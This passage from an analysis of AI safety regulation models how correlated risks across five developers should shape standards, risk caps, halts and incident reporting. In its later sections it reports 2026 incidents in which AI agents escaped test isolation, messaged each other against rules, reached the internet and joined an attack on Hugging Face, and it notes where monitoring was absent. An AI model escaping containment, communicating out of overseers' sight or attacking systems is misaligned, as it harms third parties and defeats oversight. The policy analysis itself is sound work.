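Tailored standards also produce a loss of 2.05 in this example, whether or not the foreseen shocks are related. A common standard is therefore better when developers foresee different problems but face the same surprises, because it stops each developer from counting on relief for its own problem. The advantage is small with the best tilt but much larger without tilt, when the loss is 2.35 under a common standard and 2.75 under tailored ones. A legislature that can't agree on a cautious mandate may still be able to require uniform treatment.

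Political changes can act like foreseen shocks. *Partisan Fiscal Policy in a Monetary Union* (Pina, 2000) models two countries in which parties with different preferences compete for office. In the model, a more conservative central bank is better for handling these political shocks, while a less conservative one is better for supply shocks. Welfare is also higher when the two countries' political shocks differ, because the shocks are then less likely to push policy in the same direction at the same time.

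For AI developers, the most worrying shock of this kind might be news that a foreign rival has pulled ahead. It would increase the government's temptation to relax standards for every domestic developer at once, and the developers would probably see the news before deciding how much to spend on preparation. An unexpected shortage of qualified testers would be a better reason for flexibility. Both would appear in the data as highly correlated shocks, so an overseer that measured only the correlation wouldn't know whether to ask for a stronger or a milder tilt. The overseer would also need to know when developers learned of each problem and whether they then cut back their preparations.

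The basic result also weakens if expected leniency brings a real development benefit. If lost preparation cancels only half of expected leniency, the best *M* under a common standard rises from about 0.65 to 0.82 as *r* goes from 0 to 1. The direction of the result is the same, but there is less reason to tilt the mandate at any correlation.

### When other policies push back

Governments can respond to a cautious overseer by changing other policies. Pina (1999), in *Can Conservatism Be Counterproductive?*, studies a monetary union in which national governments control taxes and spending. If they coordinate, the usual case for a conservative central bank holds. If they don't coordinate, and one country's fiscal policy harms the others, a bank that cares less about inflation than society does may be best, because it makes governments less active.

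Campoy and Negrete, in *Distortionary Taxation and Central Bank Design in a Monetary Union*, also study harmful spillovers but reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, a government that spends more has to raise taxes, which lowers output and tempts the common central bank to create more inflation for everyone. The best remedy is to give the bank an inflation target below the one society prefers. This removes the inflation bias, and coordination between the governments then makes no further difference. Their model has no shocks, so it can't show how correlation would affect the result.

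An AI version of Pina's problem would arise if states responded to a strict national overseer by subsidizing computing for their local developers, and the subsidies sped up the race. A milder overseer might then reduce total risk by giving states less reason to subsidize. This is speculative, and limiting the subsidies directly would be simpler if the national government had the power to do it.

### What AI models add

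A few models of AI regulation address parts of the problem. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market of regulators that oversee competing AI companies. If the regulators detect unsafe companies too often, they enforce caution even where society would prefer to take the risk. Under one set of assumptions, companies' behavior best matches society's preferences when the detection rate is about 0.6. Overly effective enforcement can therefore do the same harm as too much tilt, and a legislature that strengthens both at once may make companies too cautious.

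Laufer and colleagues allow separate safety thresholds for the general-purpose developer and the specialist, which is a form of tailoring. But these developers work on successive stages of one product, so the model doesn't cover rivals that each want any exception the other gets.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) uses transparency to hold a regulator to its mandate. The regulator publishes all its payments and its decisions about who may join the scheme, so everyone can see when it departs from the rules. The paper acknowledges that participants may not act on what they see, since a developer that still benefits from the scheme has a reason to stay. Tailored standards could make them even less likely to act. If the regulator broke its mandate by giving A an unjustified exception, A would have no reason to complain, and the other four might prefer to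 ask for their own.

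## Shared risks and the strictness of standards

When developers share risks, the overseer may need a stricter standard, a more lenient one or the same one as before, depending on how much harm several failures do together compared with one. To isolate this effect, the calculations below hold each developer's chance of failure fixed and change only how often failures coincide. They leave out correlated costs and benefits, which affect the tilt of the mandate.

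### Four ways harms can combine

Suppose each of the five developers has a 2% chance of a serious failure this year, and the overseer can cut that to 1% by tightening everyone's standard.

In the simplest case, harms add up. If each failure leaks the data of a different group of customers, two leaks do twice the damage of one. Tightening the standard reduces the expected number of failures from 0.10 to 0.05, however often failures coincide, so correlation doesn't affect which standard is best.

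Failures that happen together can also cause more harm than the sum of their separate harms, as when they overwhelm the same emergency crews. For example, if harm grows with the square of the number of failures, one failure causes 1 unit of harm, two cause 4 and five cause 25. Reed and colleagues describe a version of this risk in finance, where AI agents with similar models and overlapping training data may settle on the same strategies without colluding, so many firms could make the same bad trade together. Financial regulators have tools for protecting the system as a whole, but Reed and colleagues point out that these tools are aimed at human failures, not those that emerge when AI agents interact.

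A single failure may also be enough to cause a catastrophe, as in Gan's model of the race. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives the example of an idealistic founder who believes he has made superhuman AI safe and releases it, ignoring the few outsiders who know what he is doing. The more founders there are like him, the more likely one of them is to make a catastrophic mistake.

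Finally, a catastrophe may require every developer to fail. If a model from developer A starts breaking into computer systems, for example, defenders might use models from developers B to E to find it and close the security holes. They would be helpless only if all five models had failed.

| How harms combine | Measure | Unrelated failures, before and after tightening | Fully shared failures, before and after tightening |
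| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They add up | Expected harm | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.10 → 0.05 |
| They grow with the square | Expected harm | 0.11 → 0.05 | 0.50 → 0.25 |
| One failure is enough | Chance of catastrophe | 9.6% → 4.9% | 2% → 1% |
| All five must fail | Chance of catastrophe | 3 in a billion → 1 in 10 billion | 2% → 1% |

If one developer's failure is enough to cause a disaster, tightening standards reduces the risk by 4.7 percentage points when the five developers' failures are unrelated. The reduction is only 1 point when they always fail together, because there is then one chance of disaster instead of five. If a disaster requires all five to fail, tightening standards achieves almost nothing when failures are unrelated, because it is already very unlikely that all five will fail.

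Suppose the stricter standard burdens the public as much as a 2-percentage-point increase in the chance of catastrophe would. If one developer's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the standard is worth imposing when failures are unrelated but not when they are fully shared. If all five developers must fail, it is never worth imposing. If the burden is equivalent to half a percentage point instead, the standard is worth imposing in all these cases except when all five must fail and their failures are unrelated.

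An overseer often won't know whether one failure is enough to cause the harm or all five are needed. If failures are fully shared, tightening the standard saves 1 point in either case. If they are unrelated, it saves 4.7 points multiplied by the probability that one failure is enough. Unrelated failures therefore justify a stricter standard than shared ones whenever that probability is above about 21%. For dangers such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, it is probably well above that, since one leaked model could be enough.

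### Which faults the standard removes

The analysis so far has assumed that tighter standards reduce every kind of risk by the same proportion, but real requirements reduce some risks more than others. Better training for a developer's own security staff removes faults at that developer, while replacing a flawed software package that all five developers use removes a fault they share.

Suppose half of each developer's 2% risk comes from faults that hit everyone at once and half from its own faults. Halving either part lowers each developer's risk to about 1.5%, but the effects on the public differ:

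| | Before | Own faults halved | Shared faults halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number of failures | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Expected harm if it grows with the square | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 5.9% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Chance that all five fail | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

If one developer's failure is enough to cause the harm, the overseer should focus on the developers' individual faults, because each of the five developers has its own. If the main danger is several developers failing together, the overseer should focus on the suppliers, contractors and methods they share.

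Sometimes changing one developer's methods reduces the risk of catastrophe more than tightening the standard for all five. Suppose each developer has a 2% risk of failure, they share all of that risk, and a catastrophe requires every developer to fail. The probability of catastrophe is then 2%, and halving everyone's risk reduces it to 1%. If developer E instead switched to methods with an unrelated 2% risk, the probability would fall to 0.04%. But if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, E's switch would raise the probability from 2% to almost 4%. That increase is a weak argument for making developers use identical methods, because a common method might raise each developer's own risk, which the calculation holds fixed.

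Correlation also matters inside each company. Developers often rely on defense in depth, stacking several safety techniques so that one catches what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that the extra layers add no protection if the techniques always fail together. Two techniques that each fail 14% of the time let through about 2% of dangers if their failures are unrelated and 14% if their failures always coincide. The paper concludes that development should be more cautious when techniques share weaknesses, and that a technique with different weaknesses is especially valuable.

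Correlation between one developer's safety techniques raises that developer's own risk, while correlation between developers affects only how often they fail together. This is consistent with the result that shared failures between developers can justify leniency. An overseer that finds the same weak technique at all five companies has learned both that each company's risk is higher and that the companies' risks overlap, and the higher risk may matter more.

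### How much stricter when joint harm grows faster

With a few more assumptions, it is possible to calculate how much correlation should tighten a standard. Let *q* be the amount of activity that the standard permits each developer, such as the number of people who may use a model. A stricter standard means a smaller *q*. Each unit of activity brings a benefit *b*, and a unit at developer *i* causes harm *u*ᵢ, which nobody knows in advance. Let every *u*ᵢ have mean 1 and variance 1, and let *r* be the correlation between any two of them. (In the discussion of tilt, *r* was the correlation between costs and benefits.)

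The total amount of harm is *q* times the sum of the *u*ᵢ. If the damage to society is *d*/2 times the square of this total, the overseer needs the expected square of the sum. That is the square of its mean plus its variance:

*N*² + *N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*r* = *N*(*N* + 1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

The public's expected net benefit is therefore

*Nbq* − ½*dq*²*N*(*N* + 1 + (*N* − 1)*r*),

which is largest when

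*q* = *b* / [*d*(*N* + 1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)].

With five developers, the expression in parentheses is 6 when *r* = 0, 8 when *r* = 0.5 and 10 when *r* = 1. The overseer should cut permitted activity to 75% of its *r* = 0 level when *r* = 0.5 and to 60% when *r* = 1.

The more uncertain the harm is, the larger the cut. When *r* = 1, permitted activity falls only to 84% if the variance is ¼ instead of 1, but to 36% if the variance is 4. If everyone knows the harm per unit exactly, the standard stays the same because there is no uncertainty to be correlated.

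The result also requires uncertainty to grow with activity. Suppose instead that each developer causes *q* units of harm plus a random amount that doesn't depend on *q*. If these random amounts have variance *s*², the expected square of the total is

*N*²*q*² + *Ns*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

Correlation raises the second term, so the public is worse off. But *q* doesn't appear in that term, and the best choice is *q* = *b*/(*dN*) whatever the correlation. Restricting activity can't reduce a danger that is the same size at every level of activity. (If damage grew with the cube of total harm, correlation would matter even here, because each extra unit of activity would do more damage in a bad year.)

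Both kinds of uncertainty are plausible for frontier AI. If nobody knows how often a model helps attackers, limiting the number of users also limits the possible error. The chance that spies steal a finished model probably depends much less on how many people use it. An overseer worried about correlated thefts would do better to require stronger security than to restrict access.

### A cap on each company or on all of them

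The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a standard that directly limits risk. For example, each company could be required to incur less than a 1% existential risk per month, meaning the risk that AI permanently takes control from humanity and possibly causes extinction. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

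The figure comes from a judgment that good regulation could reduce the total risk of AI takeover to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project assumes three companies and gets an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month. The maximum monthly risk would be higher than this average because the early months are probably less dangerous. The project acknowledges that even 1% is enormous by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

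The arithmetic holds if the companies' risks are unrelated and the dangerous period lasts 18 months, the project's estimate for development at full speed. But the project also thinks the United States could afford about a year of delay. If that extended the period to 30 months, three companies with unrelated risks of 1% a month would produce a total risk of about 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require an average risk of about 0.57% a month per company.

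A cap on each company's risk doesn't limit the total risk unless the number of companies and the overlap between their risks are also known. The table gives the chance of catastrophe over one year if every company is at its limit and one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. In the last column, the sum of the five companies' monthly risks is capped at 1%, or 0.2% each.

| Share of each company's risk that is common to all | Three companies, 1% each | Five companies, 1% each | Five companies, 1% in total |
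| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 45% | 11% |
| Half | 21% | 30% | 7% |
| All | 11% | 11% | 2% |

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Tiers* that discussions of risk management focus on individual companies, although society accepts the risk from all of them together. They want standardized assessments so that governments can see the total risk and what each system contributes to it.

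If one failure is enough, a cap on the sum of the companies' risks is safer, because the chance that at least one company fails can't exceed that sum, however correlated the risks are. The overseer can therefore keep the total below 1% a month without estimating how far the risks overlap. This matters because the evidence available in late 2026 is consistent with almost any degree of overlap. If the companies would all have to fail, a cap on each company provides the same protection, because the chance that all of them fail can't exceed the chance that any particular one does.

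Capping the sum of the companies' risks counts a shared fault five times. If the risks are fully shared, five companies limited to 0.2% each produce a total of only 0.2% a month, and the public gives up benefits for more safety than it asked for. The overseer could correct this by counting a proven shared fault once. If half of each company's risk were common to all, the same 1% total would allow about 0.33% per company instead of 0.2%. It makes sense to ask developers to prove the overlap, because wrongly assuming it is more dangerous than wrongly ignoring it. An overseer that allowed each company 1% because it thought their risks were fully shared would expect a yearly risk of 11%, but the actual risk could be 45% if the companies' risks were independent.

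A total cap also has to be divided among companies. With equal shares, a sixth company would cut everyone's monthly allowance from 0.20% to 0.17%, so existing companies would have a reason to oppose newcomers. Without a total cap, though, each new developer can add to the total risk. When Gan keeps the danger from each developer's research fixed and adds developers one at a time, total risk rises at every step from one to five, even though developers sometimes slow down in response.

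Dividing the cap is harder if the overseer can measure a company's activity, such as its computing power, but not the danger per unit. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) studies a regulator who knows the average harm from an activity but not whether the users who value it most also cause the most harm. The policy with the best worst-case result is a ceiling on each user's activity. A tax might not reduce the most harmful users' activity, because they might also be the most willing to pay. By the same logic, letting AI companies trade computing allowances could concentrate computing power at the most dangerous company. A uniform tax can be better if the regulator knows how harm varies with willingness to pay. The model assumes many small users whose harms add up, so it is only a loose guide for five large developers.

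Any numerical cap depends on the quality of the risk estimates. If assessors rate every company's risk at 1% a month when the true figure is 2%, five companies with unrelated risks have a 70% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. Assessors who share methods could easily all make this mistake. Caputo and colleagues recommend larger safety buffers where measurement is worse and potential harm is greater. They also think the severity of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate at all, so a precise cap on existential risk seems optimistic. The AI Futures Project warns that companies would press assessors to find little risk, and that a hostile government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked.

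The project hopes that a cap would encourage companies to agree on safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient. This would probably lower each company's risk, but it would also make the remaining risks more similar. If one company's failure is enough to cause a disaster, both changes benefit the public. But if joint failures are the main danger, the overseer would have to check that the companies weren't replacing five smaller, unrelated flaws with one flaw in the common algorithm.

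A national cap can also fail to limit the world's risk. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country that restrains its companies while a rival six months behind keeps racing. In his example, a monthly ceiling makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the global risk of one. The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end, when models are most capable, so the rival can catch up at a dangerous stage. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly.

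### Which limits an overseer can guarantee

An overseer may promise the public a ceiling on risk and promise companies that compliance won't delay them by more than, say, a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that the overseer may be unable to keep both promises, because nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces risk.

His scenario lasts 30 months, combining the AI Futures Project's 18 months of development with its year of possible delay. The ceiling on the hazard (the monthly rate of catastrophe) is 4.9% for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

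At the productivity that Gan infers from the project's judgments, halving the hazard takes 2.9 months even if every chip is used for safety research. The required halvings take at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no rule can satisfy both promises, even by pausing, slowing down or reordering the work.

Gan then gives a plan that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. For the first year, all computing power goes to safety research. The company then follows its original development path a year late. By then, computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. At the 69% level, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have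 received over five years. If productivity is between 57% and 69% of the assumed level, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

By his formulas, if the cap were 1% a month for all companies combined, productivity would have to be at least 80% of the assumed level for any plan to work, and about 93% for Gan's plan. At the assumed productivity, meeting a cap one-fifth as high takes almost seven more months of safety research using all computing power. If the companies' risks are unrelated, an overseer that switches from a cap on each of five companies to the same cap on their combined risk should expect a delay of roughly that length.

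A monthly ceiling can still allow a high total risk. A hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months would produce a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than development at full speed. The plans Gan simulates do much better because their hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time, but the rule doesn't require this. A budget for the whole period would limit the total directly. An overseer that allowed a total risk of 10% could let companies take more risk in the difficult final months if they had taken little enough earlier.

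Rules that fix how companies divide their computing power make the dates predictable, but the risk then depends on how well safety research works. If it doesn't work at all, slowing down can be harmful, because dangerous models are in use for longer before the period ends. In that case, minimum shares for customers and safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in the scenario. A ceiling instead leaves the dates uncertain. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, Gan's version delays development by 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, by 52 months. The commitment problem applies here too, because a government facing that delay would be under heavy pressure to lift the ceiling.

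The percentages are only as reliable as the scenario, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way. An overseer should therefore find out what companies can achieve before it promises a number.

### Weak standards that lower safety

Developers can respond to a standard by doing less safety work than before. For this reason, weak standards that apply only to specialists can backfire in the model by Laufer and colleagues. The general-purpose developer knows that the specialists must reach the required level anyway, so it can save money by leaving the safety work to them.

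This example uses their basic model with invented numbers. The general developer raises safety from zero to *g* at a cost of *g*²/2. The specialist then raises it from *g* to *h* at a cost of (*h* − *g*)²/2. The finished product earns 2*h*, which the two split equally.

Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each add one unit of safety, and the product reaches 2. The developer earns 2 minus its cost of 0.5, or 1.5. Suppose the overseer requires the specialist to deliver at least 1.6. If the developer does nothing, the specialist must add 1.6 instead of the one unit it would choose. It still makes a profit of 0.32, so it stays in business. The developer receives 1.6 at no cost, which is better than 1.5, so it does nothing, and the standard reduces safety from 2 to 1.6.

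Any requirement between 1.5 and 2 backfires in this example. Below 1.5, the developer earns more by doing its share. Above 2, the specialist has to deliver more than the unregulated market did. The overseer can also prevent the problem by requiring the developer to reach 1 before handing over the model. The specialist then chooses to go to 2. In a numerical example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues find that a standard for the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three fields. Adding a standard for the developer avoids this and raises the safety of the least safe product.

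Such a standard might also make failures more correlated. Hundreds of specialists may build on one general-purpose model, and they all inherit any weakness its developer leaves in it. If the developer does less safety work and each specialist does more, less of that work goes into the model they share. This is an inference from Laufer and colleagues' result, since they treat safety as a single number. It suggests that a weak standard for specialists could do the most damage when failures that happen together cause more harm than the same failures would separately.

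Sharing can also make developers more careful. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and each developer's research adds to a danger they all face. In the model, developers slow down to the pace that a common rule would set, even without one. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish, so an overseer shouldn't relax its standards just because developers share some of their research.

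### Choosing how strict to be

An overseer can use a different row of this table for each danger, because developers' risks combine differently for a stolen model than for a simultaneous outage. If it can't tell whether one failure would be enough to cause the harm, it is safer to assume that it would.

| How harms combine | Effect of more shared risk on strictness | Limit that holds at any correlation | Where extra safety work helps most |
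| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They add up | None | A cap on the sum of the companies' expected harm | Wherever risk is cheapest to reduce |
| They grow faster than the sum | Stricter, if the standard also reduces the uncertain part of the harm | A standard set as if all risks were shared | Common suppliers, methods and general-purpose models |
| One failure is enough | More lenient, but only if the overlap is proven | A cap on the sum of the companies' risks | Each company's own faults |
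| All must fail | Stricter | A cap on each company's risk | Shared faults, and keeping at least one developer different |

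## Changing standards after an incident at one developer

Suppose developer A reports that one of its models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's computers. The overseer can tighten A's standard, tighten everyone's, or wait for an investigation. The choice depends largely on whether the incident came from something specific to A or from a flaw it shares with developers B to E.

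### What one incident reveals about the others

Say that before the incident the overseer thought there was a 10% chance that all five developers shared a serious flaw, such as a weak method of isolating models. With the flaw, each developer has a 20% chance of an incident in any month. Without it, the chance is 2%, so the average is 3.8%. After A's incident, the probability of a shared flaw is

(0.1 × 0.20) / (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.020/0.038 ≈ 53%.

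B's risk for the next month rises to about 11.5%, although nothing at B has changed. The overseer can learn more by having the other developers search their past records for similar incidents.

| What the overseer knows | Probability of a shared flaw | Another developer's risk next month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No incident yet | 10% | 3.8% |
| A has had an incident | 53% | 11.5% |
| B then finds one too | 92% | 18.5% |
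| B to E search one month of records and find nothing | 33% | 7.9% |
| B to E search three months of records and find nothing | 9% | 3.6% |

The last two rows assume that any flaw was there the whole time and that developers find and report every incident. If they report only a quarter of their incidents, the probability is still 39% after three months with no reported incidents.

The starting belief matters a lot, and nobody has a good estimate of it. An overseer that began at 2% would reach 17% after A's incident, and one that began at 30% would reach 81%.

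This calculation also raises A's estimated risk by the same amount as B's, which isn't realistic, because A may have a flaw of its own. If each developer separately has a 10% chance of an equally serious flaw that the others don't share, A's estimated monthly risk rises from 5.4% to 14.6% after its incident, and every other developer's rises to 9.8%. The overseer then has reason to tighten every developer's standard, and A's the most.

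### When to halt everyone

Let *h* be the cost of halting one developer for a month, including the benefits its customers lose, and let *d* be the damage from an incident. Assume that a halt prevents all incidents while it lasts. If there is no shared flaw, halting a developer wastes *h* − 0.02*d*, since it still avoids the ordinary 2% risk. If there is a shared flaw, failing to halt costs 0.20*d* − *h*. A general halt is worthwhile if the probability of a shared flaw is above

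(*h* − 0.02*d*) / (0.18*d*),

which is the cost of a false halt divided by the sum of the two costs.

If an incident does 10 times as much damage as a month's halt, the threshold is 44%, and A's incident is enough to justify halting everyone. If it does 8 times as much, the threshold is 58%, and A's incident isn't enough. One incident changes the decision only if this ratio is between about 9 and 26. Below that range, a general halt would do more harm than it prevents, even after A's incident. Above it, the overseer should have halted the developers before the incident.

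The threshold is lower if several failures do more harm together than separately. When damage grows with the square of the number of failures among B to E, the threshold at a ratio of 8 falls from 58% to 35%.

But a full halt is rarely the only option. Suppose pausing only the risky tests costs a tenth as much and removes 80% of the risk. At a ratio of 10, the narrow pause is worth 0.82*h* per developer after A's incident, compared with 0.15*h* for the full halt.

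Waiting is also risky, because if B to E carry on as normal, at least one of them has about an 11.5% chance of an incident in the first week and about a 35% chance in the first month. It therefore makes sense to restrict A immediately, pause the same risky activity at every developer, and give the others a few days to search their records. A second incident or a common cause would justify stricter measures.

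### How the companies responded in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made these decisions for themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first warning to late May, when an internal team saw signs that agents were communicating with each other and accessing the internet, both of which were forbidden. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand how much this mattered, and testing resumed.

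Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that between July 8 and July 13, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

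Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on July 21.

Anthropic began searching its own test records on July 23, and says it did so in response to OpenAI's disclosure. The first suspicious records led it to stop all its cybersecurity tests that same day, which was its first pause. By July 24 it had identified the three incidents it published on July 30, which involved its contractor Irregular.

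Outsiders have confirmed only part of this sequence. Wijk and colleagues looked at June 26 to July 13, mostly the final week. They didn't examine how OpenAI investigated or what it fixed. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The later dates come mainly from the companies' own statements.

The summer's incidents are a good reason to search records before the full investigation is complete. OpenAI published its detailed account 36 days after its first disclosure, whereas Anthropic found its incidents in about a day. Early accounts also change. In July, OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. By late August, it attributed the attack mostly to one internal research model.

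Anthropic's incidents had a different technical cause from OpenAI's, so they may not count as the second incident in the table, which raises the probability of a shared flaw to 92%. OpenAI's models exploited unknown weaknesses to get out, while Anthropic's used the open internet connection in Irregular's tests. An overseer that had asked other developers only whether they had OpenAI's bug would have missed Anthropic's cases.

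The companies did share a weakness in how they monitored tests. OpenAI monitored many of its training runs, but its monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the attack. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally checked only a sample of records afterward. Both companies also concluded that agents are more likely to stray when they can't solve a task. A request to search records should therefore describe the outcome, such as any model reaching a system outside its test, without specifying a cause.

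An overseer in July 2026 might also have started well above 10%. By then METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Both companies paused only some of their work. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and for several weeks it paused its riskier environments for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed its pauses to both the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. We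 therefore can't tell from the length of these pauses how long a pause the attack alone justified.

The cost of these pauses is also unclear. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation at $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of delayed research, which is probably the larger part of *h*.

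### Buffers borrowed from bank regulation

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a more systematic response, based on the rules regulators adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. Macroprudential rules protect the financial system as a whole, while microprudential rules protect individual banks. Mehta argues that most AI governance is microprudential. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

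Its first layer is an early-warning system. Developers, outside testers and researchers would send reports in a standard format to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to expert groups with prewritten response plans. The clearinghouse would also look for correlation, for example by raising an alarm if the same method of defeating safeguards worked at two or more developers within a reporting window. A's incident alone wouldn't trigger that alarm, so the overseer would still need a rule for the first incident.

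The second layer requires larger safety buffers for riskier models. A buffer might be stronger isolation, more audits or a slower rollout. The main risk measure is

training computation × autonomy × reach,

where autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. Two more measures count the hours of expert testing, with less weight for insiders and for testers with limited access, and how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

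In Mehta's worked example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations has an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15, for a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because its developer has disclosed only part of what the model can access, the overseer uses the top of the plausible ranges, 0.85 and 0.25, and the score doubles to 6.4 × 10²⁵. This puts the model in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. Its 1,680 hours of testing count as 588, well short of the 1,000 the tier requires.

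Banks must hold extra capital when lending across the economy grows unusually fast. Mehta would similarly tighten controls when capabilities advance quickly across the industry and relax them when progress slows. An index would force officials to explain their decision publicly, but they would keep the final say.

Mehta discusses the paper's weaknesses. All the thresholds are illustrative, and there are no experiments. Developers could game the measures, as banks did with theirs. Bank regulators responded by limiting how far a bank's own risk model can lower its requirements, and Mehta suggests a similar floor for AI. The government could also misuse the reports to spy on developers or punish those it dislikes. The analogy with banking is limited too, because there are no audited accounts of AI capability, the cycles last weeks or months instead of years, and no central bank can rescue the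 system once a dangerous model has spread. Mehta acknowledges that the ratios and tiers might therefore give false assurance.

The attack on Hugging Face shows a weakness in the risk measure. The agents were running in tests that should have been sealed, so their reach would have looked close to zero until they escaped. Mehta adds a minimum reach score for highly capable models, but the measure would have helped here only if that minimum had been high. The index could also mislead officials after a general halt, because the halt would slow progress and make the industry look calm.

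### Response plans filed in advance

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that developers have plans for preventing disasters but don't know what anyone else will do when prevention fails. The paper proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan specifying what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

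Developer B, for example, might file a promise to pause similar tests within a day of a rival's incident and to finish searching its records within a week. The overseer would then know how much of the response was already under way before it ordered anything. OpenAI has since adopted a similar internal rule. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default makes sense because a short pause causes little disruption.

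Companies with good plans could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. But a bond gives a company a reason to write narrow triggers, or to avoid finding out that one has been met.

Mengesha warns that companies may file plans they can't or won't carry out, that the scenarios may omit the danger that occurs, and that filed plans may create false confidence. Badly chosen triggers can miss dangers, which lets harm accumulate, or raise false alarms, which damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards. Even a well-chosen trigger fails if people don't believe the warning. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments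 stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Keeping developers willing to report

If every reported incident automatically halts the whole industry, developers will be slower to report. Suppose a developer loses 1 unit from a halt, and the overseer has a 20% chance of discovering a hidden incident. A developer that reports is certain to lose 1 unit, while one that stays silent has a 20% chance of losing 1 unit plus a penalty, so the penalty must exceed 4 units for reporting to be the better choice. If a report triggers only a narrow pause, from which the developer loses 0.1 units, reporting is better even without a penalty, as long as the overseer still imposes the full halt when it discovers a hidden incident.

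The real chance of discovery may be low. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. A general halt can also discourage people outside the company from reporting, since a contractor that reported A's incident would trigger a shutdown of its other customers.

Punishing only the company that reports an incident is the wrong response. In Gan's model of the race, a delay that affects only one developer hurts it much more than a delay that affects all of them, because its rivals get ahead.

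Mehta recognizes that developers may conceal progress if it would bring them stricter rules, and suggests tightening the rules gradually and predictably, and using audits and penalties for misreporting. Using the top of the range when a developer withholds information also helps, but only if the overseer knows that something is missing, so it doesn't address incidents the overseer has never heard of.

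A workable design would combine several measures:

- A first report leads to a narrow pause and a search by every developer. A general halt requires further evidence.
- A developer that reports promptly faces a lighter response from the overseer than one that hides an incident, but it remains liable for the damage.
- Searches are compulsory and auditors check a sample of the records, so that a developer can't protect itself by not looking.
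- Contractors, employees and victims can report directly to the overseer.
- The law limits what officials may do with the reports, as Mehta recommends, and the reports leave out model weights and user data.

METR's proposal would complement these measures. Under it, companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the investigations. The overseer could then base its decisions more on the causes of incidents and less on how many companies had reported one.

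### Relaxing standards again

A month without incidents during a halt is weak evidence of safety. If B has stopped the risky tests, they can't cause an incident whether or not B has the flaw, so the probability of a shared flaw stays at 53%. The overseer should instead rely on records from before the halt, the cause of A's incident and new tests under close supervision.

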